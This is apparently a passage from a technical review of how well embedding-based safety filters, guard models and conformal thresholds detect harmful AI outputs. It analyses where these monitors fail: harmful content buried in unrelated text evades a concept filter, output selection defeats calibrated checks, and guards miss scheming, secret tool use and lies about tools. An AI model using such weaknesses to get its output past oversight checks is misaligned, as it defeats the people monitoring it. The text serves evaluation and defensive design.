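Kadadekar used BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe replies, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one reply to a prompt was safe and the other unsafe. People had labelled both datasets. A jury of language models had labelled a third dataset, Aegis 2.0, in which safe and unsafe replies were not matched by prompt. Kadadekar embedded only the replies, using two standard sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. All replies to the same prompt went into the same set, whether training, validation or test.

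On the matched replies, the AUROC of predictions from the prompt alone fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both replies in a pair share one prompt. Matching had therefore removed nearly all the predictive information in the topic. The AUROCs for scores computed on replies, with the range over the four encoders, were as follows.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
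|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the reply | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe mean minus unsafe mean | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Similarity to safe replies was close to useless for telling unsafe replies from safe ones on the human-labelled collections. On Aegis, the unsafe reply was more similar to the safe prototype than the safe reply was in about 60% to 64% of pairs, which is the opposite of what the method needs. Simple features such as word length and punctuation did better than the prototype with every encoder on every collection. After correction for 12 tests, six of the prototype's results were significantly below chance and one was significantly above.

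The same embeddings gave much better results when Kadadekar subtracted the mean of the unsafe replies from the mean of the safe ones and scored replies along the resulting direction, so the encoders were not the main problem. On 1,743 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, MiniLM's prototype ranked the safe reply higher 48.3% of the time, and the difference of means did so 73.1% of the time. Refusals don't explain the pattern, since leaving out replies that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" changed both scores' AUROCs by at most 0.015.

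Neither score would make a usable filter. Kadadekar used the validation data to set thresholds that accept 5% of unsafe replies. On PKU-SafeRLHF with MiniLM, the prototype score then accepted 6.1% of the safe replies and the difference-of-means score accepted 17.0%. The figures were 1.9% and 24.5% on Aegis, and 8.2% and 8.4% on BeaverTails. Even the best combination of encoder and collection would have blocked about 70% of safe replies.

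Reversing the prototype's score would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and a developer would need labelled unsafe replies to know whether to reverse it. Kadadekar also fitted the scores on one collection and tested them on another. The prototype's AUROC ranged from 0.253 to 0.544. The difference of means was above chance in all 24 tests, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.698.

### Why safe examples do not fix the direction

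Kadadekar proves that safe replies alone cannot determine whether safe or unsafe replies will be more similar to the prototype. A two-dimensional example shows why. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a circle, so an angle describes each one. Suppose half of the safe replies are at 60° and half at −60°. Their mean is (0.5, 0), so the prototype points along 0° and every safe reply has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it.

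The unsafe replies could be in either of these arrangements:

| Unsafe replies | Their similarity to the prototype | Similarity of safe replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 90° and −90° | 0 | 0.5 | Every safe reply scores higher |
| At 30° and −30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | Every unsafe reply scores higher |

The safe replies are identical in both rows, so we can't tell which row is true from safe replies alone, however many we have. The score ranks the replies perfectly in the first row and exactly backwards in the second. There, the safe replies form two groups with their mean in between, and the unsafe replies are closer to that mean than the safe ones are.

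The general proof follows the same pattern. Let μₛ and μᵤ be the means of the safe and unsafe embeddings. The average score of safe replies minus that of unsafe replies is

(‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖.

This difference is negative whenever the unsafe mean extends farther than the safe mean in the prototype's direction. If the safe mean has a length a between 0 and 1, an unsafe mean on that line can be either shorter or longer than a. The same safe replies can therefore give a positive or a negative difference, depending on the unsafe mean.

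The difference of means avoids this problem. When we score replies by z · (μₛ − μᵤ), the average for safe replies exceeds that for unsafe ones by ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which can't be negative. In the second row of the example, μₛ − μᵤ is about (−0.37, 0). The direction has reversed, as it should, so safe replies average −0.18 and unsafe ones −0.32. The method guarantees only the order of the averages, not a high AUROC.

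The real embeddings resembled the second row in that the safe and unsafe means pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.825 and 0.999, and the unsafe mean was often longer. A mean of unit vectors is longer when the vectors are more alike, so the unsafe replies in these cases were more alike than the safe ones. The sign of the difference in average scores correctly predicted whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations of encoder and collection.

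Ordinary traffic contains some unsafe replies, so unlabelled replies can help to find the direction, but the signal is weak when few are unsafe. If a share π of the unlabelled replies is unsafe, and safe and unsafe replies are otherwise distributed as in the labelled data, the safe mean minus the unlabelled mean is π(μₛ − μᵤ), where μₛ and μᵤ are the safe and unsafe means. This difference points in the right direction, but at 5% unsafe it is only a twentieth of the gap between the safe and unsafe means. In Kadadekar's data, using different samples of safe replies shifted their mean by much more than that, 0.64 to 1.40 times the gap.

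The results matched this calculation. When 29% to 57% of the unlabelled replies were unsafe, the AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.710. At 5%, it fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. Using 80 to 634 *labelled* unsafe replies as the reference raised it to between 0.571 and 0.791. Unlabelled traffic is therefore a poor substitute for labelled unsafe replies on a service where harm is rare.

### Whether other safe-only detectors escape the problem

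Kadadekar's result is about cosine similarity to a single mean, and the audit does not claim that every safe-only detector fails. Nearest-neighbour distance would work in both rows of the example, because each unsafe reply is 30° from the closest safe one, while new safe replies would have the same positions as the old ones. Trust The Typical also uses local neighbourhoods instead of one mean, and it can flag a text for being too typical, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

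But safe examples alone cannot guarantee that these detectors will work either. If the unsafe replies also lay at 60° and −60°, no detector could separate them from the safe ones by position. In less extreme cases, nearest-neighbour distance fails when unsafe replies lie closer to the reference examples than new safe replies do. The plain distance scores on AdvBench and BeaverTails suggest that this happens with real text.

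The two papers support using a position check to recognise text of an unfamiliar kind, such as abusive posts sent to a service that normally receives instructions, or cooking questions sent to a mathematics tutor. They do not support using closeness to safe text to decide whether a reply to a sensitive question is safe, because Trust The Typical's high scores come mostly from tests in which topic, style and source also differed, and the score in Kadadekar's audit had almost no value once the topic was fixed.

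Neither paper tests Trust The Typical on human-labelled safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts. A researcher could easily run this test on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs by fitting the detector to safe replies from the training data, then scoring the two replies in each test pair. The rest of each batch would be filled with safe replies, so that other unsafe replies could not help the detector. With the best encoder, a linear classifier trained on labelled replies reached an AUROC of 0.843 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which indicates how much safety information a better score could still recover.

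## What examples of harm add

Kadadekar could not find the right scoring direction from safe replies alone, but could with labelled unsafe replies. A developer who has unsafe examples can block new samples whose embeddings are close to them, or train a classifier on both safe and unsafe examples. The unsafe examples help most with harms like those already collected, so the developer also needs to know how the check performs on new kinds of harm.

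### Blocking what resembles a listed harm

In 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that compares each finished picture with a short list of concepts. The code of Hugging Face's *safety checker* works as follows:

1. Encode the picture with CLIP.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of three "special care" vectors. If any similarity exceeds that vector's threshold, add 0.01 to every similarity in the next step, which makes the filter slightly stricter.
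3. Compute the cosine similarity between the embedding and each of 17 concept vectors, which also have their own thresholds.
4. If any of these 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, replace the picture with a black one.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples of the concepts. *DiffGuard* (2024) notes that the filter comes with the vectors but not the names of the concepts, so users can't easily see what it covers. Boykis (2022) points out that the thresholds rest on human judgement. According to a comment in the code, a stricter filter may block more harmless pictures.

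A picture passes unless it is close enough to a listed concept, so pictures of a harm missing from the list pass by default. Seventeen vectors also cover very little of the space. If embeddings pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, fewer than 1 in 10,000 would have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with any of the 17. The filter works because real embeddings are not random, and pictures of a listed concept lie close to its vector. But there is no particular reason to expect a picture of a beheading to lie near a vector for nudity.

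A picture that contains a listed harm can still pass the filter if it also contains enough unrelated content. Suppose the picture's embedding is the sum of a part of length 1 along a listed concept and an unrelated part of length b at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to the concept is 1/√(1 + b²), which is 0.71 when b is 1 and 0.45 when b is 2. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter would block the first picture and pass the second, although both contain the same amount of the listed concept. *DiffGuard* describes a similar evasion, in which the user buries the sensitive part of a prompt in a longer sentence.

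### Unsafe advice about wind turbines

*Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models* (Walker, Rothon and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a language model that reads alarms from offshore wind turbines and recommends repairs. The filter compares each recommendation with a dictionary of unsafe sentences and blocks it if it is too similar.

To test the filter, they had ChatGPT write 2,400 sentences about turbine maintenance and label each one safe or unsafe. They put 400 unsafe sentences in the dictionary and kept the other 1,600, along with 400 safe ones, for testing. These are the results for cosine similarity:

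| Similarity needed to block | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 86% | 23% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 52% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 1% |

The filter classified 84% of the sentences correctly at a threshold of 0.60, but four-fifths of the test set was unsafe. If only 1% of real recommendations were unsafe, the same filter would raise about 26 false alarms for every unsafe recommendation it caught. The test probably also overstates recall. ChatGPT wrote both the dictionary and the test sentences, so the test sentences may resemble the dictionary more than real mistakes would. Walker and colleagues call their results preliminary.

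They also give an example of the problem with negation. "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices" have a cosine similarity of 0.81, although they give opposite advice. If the dictionary contained "Ignore safe practices", the filter would block "Follow safe practices" at every threshold in the table.

Walker and colleagues hoped Wasserstein distance would improve on cosine similarity, but it did worse. Its recall was 61% at a false positive rate of 37%, while cosine similarity reached 78% at about 22%. Wasserstein distance measures how far one collection of numbers must move to match another. The method, as Walker and colleagues describe it, treats an embedding's coordinates as such a collection and so ignores which coordinate has which value, which probably explains the worse result. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, which means they are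 unrelated, but their Wasserstein distance is also 0, which means they match perfectly.

### Photographs and generated pictures

A classifier trained on many labelled examples can recognise more forms of a harm than a list of vectors can, but those examples may differ from a generator's output. Qu and colleagues tested this with about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half from image generators. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, and they agreed only moderately.

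They scored each classifier by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The results for sexual content were:

| Classifier | Source of its examples | F1, web pictures | F1, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | List of concepts | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web pictures | 0.783 | 0.678 |
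| NudeNet | Real-world pictures | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 |

NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded are the most useful pair to compare because both are linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings. NSFW_Detector did worse on generated pictures, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them. F1 also depends on how common unsafe pictures are in each collection, but a difference in that rate would tend to move both classifiers' scores in the same direction, so the training examples are a likely cause of the opposite results.

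Many of the generated sexual pictures that the classifiers missed were in an artistic style or combined several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features mattered, Qu and colleagues took 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised and made 153 variations by adding an oil-painting effect or arranging them in grids. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the variations as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid grew larger. Because the classifiers had recognised all the original photographs, their accuracy could only fall, but this does not explain why it fell further as the changes increased.

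Adding generated pictures to the training data helped, but how well a classifier transferred to other collections depended on its design. Qu and colleagues used 80% of their collection to train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings and to fine-tune LLaVA, a language model that takes pictures as input. The linear classifier did slightly better on the remaining pictures, with an F1 of 0.859 against 0.844. On five other collections, however, it averaged 0.70, while the fine-tuned LLaVA averaged 0.81. (These are plain averages of the five scores. Qu and colleagues report higher averages of 0.752 and 0.836.) A boundary in embedding space can therefore fit the known examples of harm very well and still misclassify pictures from other collections.

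### Seven failures missing from the training data

An existing guard model is hard to test on an unseen harm because its training data may include almost any known harm. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by training their own guards on a restricted collection of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from hh-rlhf, had a language model write replies with different degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model to judge how harmful each reply was.

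Feng and colleagues then collected examples of seven kinds of failure that this training data was meant to exclude. To check whether the data contained any, they had a language model search it for each kind. The model flagged fewer than 3% of conversations for each of six kinds, but 7.8% for replies that try to control the user. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the model.

They tested whether two measures of novelty could help the guard. One was the perplexity of the conversation under a language model trained on harmless conversations. The other was Mahalanobis distance from harmless conversations, computed on the guard's own internal representations. The combined score is

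S = S_guard + λ · S_novelty,

where λ is a weight. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on *familiar* harmful conversations, so they could set it without examples of the seven failures. When using both novelty measures, they put them on a common scale and averaged them.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the check flags totals above 6. A harmless conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets −4 + 6 = 2 and passes. Another conversation with the same guard score but a distance of 110 gets −4 + 11 = 7, so the check flags it. A large enough distance can override a guard score that indicates no harm.

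Feng and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The table shows the share of harmful conversations that each version then caught. The guards were built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Type of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
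| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using tools in secret | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
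| **Average of the seven unseen failures** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| **Reported average, including familiar harm** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both novelty measures raised recall on the unseen failures by about 8 percentage points, but the check still missed about 61% of them on average. Recall improved most for jailbreaks and hardly at all for insecure code and lies about tools.

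Perplexity probably does badly on tool failures because Feng and colleagues average it over the whole conversation. Suppose ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10. If 4 of a conversation's 200 tokens have a perplexity of 100, the average rises only to 11.8. If half the tokens have a perplexity of 20, the average rises to 15. Extreme flattery affects many words, while a false claim that a tool worked may affect only a few. Averaging therefore obscures the false claim, much as unrelated detail in a picture obscured the listed concept.

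Insecure code shows how a relative improvement can mislead. One example is a web application that inserts a visitor's text straight into a database command, which could let an attacker alter the command. In the largest Qwen guard, conversations with insecure code lay far from the line of familiar conversations, where using distance gives the largest relative improvement over the guard alone. But recall for insecure code rose only from zero to 3.2%, while recall for flattery, which lay closer to the line, rose from 55.7% to 62.2%.

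### Examples of harm also improve the distance score

Mahalanobis distance in this experiment was measured from a reference set of harmless conversations, but it also benefited from harmful ones, because the guard that supplied the embeddings was trained on both. Feng and colleagues also tested distance in embeddings from the original Gemma model, before it was trained to classify harm. The guard alone caught 31.3% of the unseen failures on average. Adding distance in the original model's embeddings raised this only to 32.1%, while adding distance in the guard's own embeddings instead raised it to 38.1%.

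Both versions used the embedding of the last token. The guard makes its safety decision from that token, so its training probably concentrates safety information there. Averaging the guard's embeddings over all tokens removed nearly all the benefit. If Feng and colleagues chose the last token because it did best on the seven failures, the 38.1% is slightly optimistic, since they would have used the test data to make that choice.

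The benefit also shrank when the check had to raise fewer false alarms. With the false positive rate at 0.5%, the guard alone had a reported average recall of 33.7%, and the best combination with perplexity or distance reached 36.0%. (The table containing these figures disagrees slightly with the main results at a false positive rate of 1%.)

Feng and colleagues emphasise that adding novelty measures can improve recall as much as using a larger guard. Their smallest Qwen guard, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average recall of 36.7% with both measures, while a guard about 20 times its size had 36.0% without them. The Gemma results do not support this claim, since the smallest guard had an average recall of 34.8% with both measures and the largest had 40.4% without them.

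Training the guard on examples of other harms raised recall more than adding novelty measures did. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus examples of the other six, then tested it on the one left out. Average recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both novelty measures. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, and on secret tool use from 2.8% to 40.7%. Some of this improvement came from overlap between the failures, since two of them involve tools. Recall on insecure code, which resembles none of the others, was only 1.9%.

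Feng and colleagues are more cautious about these results. They also trained separate guards, each with one added failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. On most failures, this did about as well as the single guard trained on all six, so they conclude that diverse examples help with only some failures. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because each separate guard has a false positive rate of 1%, so the six together could flag up to 6% of harmless conversations.

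### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The guard alone flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to only 10.9%. The 20 Swahili examples cut the share for distance to 7.6% and left average recall on the benchmark unchanged at 44.8%.

Twenty examples can make such a difference because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the reference data. Suppose 40,000 reference conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

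1 + (20 / 40,000) × 100² = 6.

The standard deviation is now √6, or about 2.45, so a Swahili conversation is about 41 standard deviations away instead of 100.

But a harmful Swahili conversation at the same point in embedding space would also move from 100 standard deviations to 41. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the test doesn't show whether the corrected detector would still catch them. The guard's perfect result has the same limitation, because a guard that passed everything in Swahili would raise no false alarms either. A developer who adds harmless examples to fix false alarms in a language should also measure recall on harmful text in that language.

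The Swahili result is a reason to be careful with Trust The Typical's steady scores across 14 languages. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless English text and 98.4% of all text in another language, whether harmful or not. Its AUROC for separating harmful text in that language from harmless English text would be about 0.987, slightly above Trust The Typical's scores, even though it had learned nothing about harm.

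Trust The Typical uses different encoders and a different score, so language may not affect its scores this strongly. Measuring how often it flags harmless text in each language, at the threshold a developer intends to use, would show how large the effect is.

### Modelling the prompt as well as the reply

Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the prompt. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about a missing parcel and an assistant that immediately grants a $250 refund. Neither text looks dangerous alone. The paper's method uses labelled examples of both safe and unsafe text, and models how the embedding changes from one token to the next.

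1. Encode each token of the prompt and the reply, which gives two sequences of embeddings.
2. Extend each embedding with extra numbers computed from it, so that a linear formula can capture more complicated patterns.
3. Fit a matrix that predicts the next token's embedding from the current extended one. Do this separately for safe replies, unsafe replies, safe prompts and unsafe prompts.
4. For a new prompt and reply, add up the squared prediction errors. Let Rₛ and Rᵤ be the totals for the reply under the safe and unsafe matrices, and Pₛ and Pᵤ the totals for the prompt.
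5. Compute √(Rᵤ + Pᵤ) − √(Rₛ + Pₛ), and flag the reply if the result is below a threshold.

If Rᵤ is 9, Pᵤ is 7, Rₛ is 16 and Pₛ is 9, the score is √16 − √25 = −1. The unsafe matrices predicted the text better, so a check with a threshold of zero flags the text.

Akrout and colleagues measured F1 with and without the prompt, using three language models as encoders. The results include:

| Collection and encoder | Length of text | Reply only | Prompt and reply |
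|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama-3 | Any | 0.721 | 0.738 |
| Aegis, Llama-3 | 150 tokens or more | 0.728 | 0.770 |
| Aegis, Qwen3-Embed | Any | 0.729 | 0.719 |
| BeaverTails, Llama-3 | Any | 0.777 | 0.787 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen3-Embed | Any | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| BeaverTails, Mistral | 150 tokens or more | 0.856 | 0.863 |

Adding the prompt usually helped a little, and it helped most with long texts from Aegis. With Qwen3-Embed, it made no difference on BeaverTails and slightly reduced F1 on Aegis.

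The higher scores for long texts on BeaverTails are weak evidence for Akrout and colleagues' suggestion that longer texts contain more information about safety, because a check that flagged every reply would also score higher on them. The reported recall, accuracy and F1 together imply that about 55% of all the test replies were unsafe, compared with about 67% of those in the longest group. Flagging every reply would therefore give an F1 of about 0.71 on the whole test set and 0.80 on the longest group. Using the prompt alone, Qwen3-Embed scored only slightly better, at 0.731 and 0.834.

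It is also doubtful that the method detects harm arising from the combination of a prompt and a reply. With a threshold of zero, the check flags a pair when

(Rᵤ − Rₛ) + (Pᵤ − Pₛ) < 0.

The first bracket depends on the reply and the second on the prompt, and no term describes how they fit together. Suppose a user asks one of two questions about replacing a fuse:

| Question | "Yes, do that." | "No, don't do that." |
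|---|---|---|
| "Should I turn the power off first?" | Safe | Unsafe |
| "Should I leave the power on?" | Unsafe | Safe |

The check classifies all four pairs correctly only if the score, which is the sum of the two brackets, is zero or more for both safe pairs and negative for both unsafe pairs. The safe scores would then add up to zero or more, and the unsafe scores to less than zero. But the two totals must be equal, because the safe pairs contain the same two questions and the same two answers as the unsafe pairs. The check therefore gets at least one pair wrong.

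An encoder that reads the prompt before the reply could avoid this, because its embeddings of the reply could then reflect the prompt. Akrout and colleagues attribute Llama-3's improvement on Aegis to the model's ability to capture how prompts and replies interact. A simpler explanation is that some prompts are more likely than others to receive unsafe replies. Kadadekar removed this effect of topic by comparing replies to the same prompt.

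## Thresholds, guarantees and generators steered by the score

Developers usually set a check's threshold on harmless samples, which are easier to collect than harmful ones. *Conformal calibration* does this in a way that limits false alarms whatever encoder or score the developer uses. However, it does not limit missed harms, and it can fail when the developer uses the score to steer the generator.

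### Setting a threshold from harmless samples

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this method as a way to detect samples from a different distribution than a reference set.

1. Fit the position score s to one set of harmless samples and then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the score of n other harmless samples, called the calibration samples.
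3. For a new sample x, count the calibration samples whose scores are as low as s(x) or lower. A low score means that a sample is unusual.
4. Compute the *conformal p-value*, p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
5. Flag x if p(x) is at most α, the false positive rate the developer will accept.

With 999 calibration samples and α = 0.01, the check flags x if at most nine calibration samples score as low as x or lower, which puts x among the ten lowest of all 1,000 scores.

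Samples are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they are drawn independently from one distribution. If x is harmless and exchangeable with the 999 calibration samples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the lowest ten is therefore 1%, and ties can only reduce this chance. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the score is useless for detecting harm.

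The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a developer needs at least 99 calibration samples to flag anything at α = 0.01.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Bates and colleagues show that, across sets of 999 samples, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 7% of developers with sets of this size would therefore have a true rate above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues also derive a way to adjust p-values upward so that false alarms stay within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration samples, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the check flags fewer samples, including fewer harmful ones.

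The limit covers only harmless samples that are exchangeable with the calibration samples, which the Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' test were not.

### Why the limit does not cover missed harms

The calculation uses no harmful samples, so the limit on false alarms holds no matter how many harmful samples pass. Recall could be below 1% if harmful samples scored as more typical than harmless ones, as they did with plain distance scores on several collections of harmful requests.

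A developer who has examples of harm can calibrate on those instead. Suppose there are 99 harmful calibration samples, and the check passes a new sample only if no more than four of them score as high or higher. By the same argument about ranks, a new harmful sample has at most a 5% chance of passing. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that researchers use similar p-values to find samples with a desirable property.

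But this limit holds only for harmful samples that are exchangeable with the ones the developer collected. It doesn't cover new kinds of harm, which a position check is supposed to catch. There is also no longer a guarantee that a minimum share of harmless samples will pass, so if the score separates the groups poorly, the check may block nearly everything.

### When harmful outputs are rare

Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. The check has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45%, about the average Feng and colleagues reported for their Gemma guard with both novelty measures.

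| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,044 | 989,956 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 223 flagged outputs is harmful. Of the 989,956 outputs that pass, 55 are harmful, or about 0.0056%. The risk before the check was 0.010%, so a pass lowers it by a little under half. The developer could truthfully report that more than 99.99% of passed outputs are harmless, but 99.99% of all outputs were harmless before the check.

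When harm is rare, a pass multiplies the risk by about

(1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate),

which is 0.55/0.99, or 0.56, in this example. To reduce the risk tenfold at the same false positive rate, the check would need a recall of about 90%. If recall were only 1%, equal to the false positive rate, a pass would not change the risk at all. Conformal calibration can justify the figure of 9,999 false alarms, on average, but the 45 harmful outputs caught depend on a recall that someone has to measure on harmful samples.

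A developer may prefer to limit the share of flagged outputs that are false alarms, known as the *false discovery rate*. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate when applied to conformal p-values. To keep the rate at or below 10% among m outputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, then flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

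In the example, m is 1,000,000. With 999 calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so k must be at least 10,000. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 10,000 outputs score lower than every calibration sample, which is very unlikely when only 100 are harmful. To flag just 45 outputs, the developer would need about 222,000 calibration samples, and all 45 outputs would have to score lower than every calibration sample. When harmful outputs are this rare, limiting the share of false alarms mostly prevents the check from flagging anything.

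### When a detector can be learned from familiar samples

Conformal calibration needs few assumptions because it limits only one kind of error. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm trained only on familiar samples can keep both kinds low. They consider a family of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm approaches the best available rule as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family. The proofs do not depend on what makes the unfamiliar samples different, so "familiar" can stand for harmless and "unfamiliar" for harmful.

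Detection is generally not learnable if the distributions of harmless and harmful outputs can overlap. Suppose half of the harmless outputs and half of the harmful ones fall in the same region, spread in the same way. The best rule passes everything in that region if 1% of all outputs are harmful, but blocks everything there if 99% are. The harmless samples look the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them learns the same rule and cannot match the best one in both.

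Detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions never overlap. Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 harmless samples between 0 and 1 on a line. Harmful samples might all lie beyond 1 or in the small gaps between the harmless ones, and the training set fits both possibilities. Fang and colleagues prove that this impossibility holds for families of rules with limited flexibility, which usually include neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the result to rules of any kind and show that it still holds if the algorithm may take as many samples as it needs.

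Both papers find extra assumptions that make detection learnable. These are the main ones, with some technical conditions left out:

| Assumption | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| A gap of known size separates harmless samples from harmful ones | With enough examples, nearly every harmless sample has a harmless example closer than the gap, and no harmful sample does |
| The groups do not overlap, and the density of one of them cannot change abruptly | Harmful samples cannot be packed into tiny gaps between harmless examples |
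| Only finitely many different samples are possible, the groups do not overlap, and the network is large enough | The training set eventually includes nearly every harmless sample that is at all common |
| The two groups together cover a limited region with no very sparse or very dense parts, and some available rule separates them perfectly | A part of the region with no harmless examples must contain harmful samples |
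| There are finitely many possible harmless distributions, and for each one a single rule is close to the best against every harmful distribution that might accompany it | The algorithm only has to work out which harmless distribution it has |

For a safety check, each assumption is a claim about harm that harmless examples cannot confirm. If harmful samples were always at least some minimum distance from harmless ones, a developer could treat every sample within that distance of a safe example as safe. But a stew recipe with one poisonous ingredient can lie closer than that to a harmless recipe. Even if such a gap exists, it may not help much. If harmless samples fill a region ten gaps wide in each of 20 directions, more than 10²⁰ examples are needed to have one within a gap of every point.

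The assumption of finitely many samples is true of text with a maximum length, but that doesn't make the assumption any more useful. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of the harmless ones.

Despite these results, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have some of these favourable properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images can be recognised when both their subject and their style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They leave open what is possible when the images are similar and the distributions may overlap. Trust The Typical shows the same pattern, with high scores when topic and style differed and near-chance scores on closely matched replies. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*,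 extends the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to compare detectors, and again finds both impossibility results and conditions that avoid them.

### Why a search finds the model's errors

The generators discussed so far produce their outputs without using the score. Developers can also use a predictive model to steer a generator, for instance by choosing the designs with the best predicted value of some property. The outputs then depend on the model's predictions, including its mistakes.

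Suppose 1,000 candidate proteins all have a true brightness of 0, and a model predicts their brightness with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 3.2 on average. A developer who makes that protein expects a brightness of 3.2 and gets 0, although the model's predictions are right on average. With 1,000,000 candidates, the highest prediction will be about 4.9 on average, so the overestimate grows as the developer searches more candidates.

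Searching is still worthwhile if the candidates differ in true brightness. If true brightness also has a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction is about 4.6, with half coming from true brightness and half from error.

Errors are often larger far from the training data, so the search favours distant candidates. Suppose all 1,000 candidates again have a true brightness of 0, but the errors for 100 distant ones have a standard deviation of 3. The highest prediction averages about 7.5 among these 100 and 3.2 among the other 900, so the search will nearly always choose a distant protein.

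The same selection can cause a hazard model to miss harmful samples. Suppose 1,000 candidate molecules all have a toxicity of 12, anything above 10 is harmful, and the model's forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 23 of the molecules will have a forecast below 10, and a filter that accepts forecasts below 10 will pass them even though they are all harmful.

Steering a generator by a position score also makes its outputs no longer comparable to the calibration samples. Suppose a developer has a chatbot write 1,000 drafts of a reply and releases the one with the highest score. The check would flag the released draft only if it flagged all 1,000, so it would hardly ever flag anything, whether or not the drafts were harmful. Someone who tries to get harmful output past a check also selects outputs that the check misses, so recall measured on ordinary outputs probably overstates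 the check's recall against such a person.

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, explain that a protein can be new in its sequence, its structure or the value of a property, such as a higher melting point than anyone has observed. To find a new property value, the designer has to search away from the training data, where the model is least trustworthy. They stress that novelty is a matter of degree. A melting point one degree higher may be within reach of current methods, while an enzyme for a completely new reaction is much harder to design reliably.

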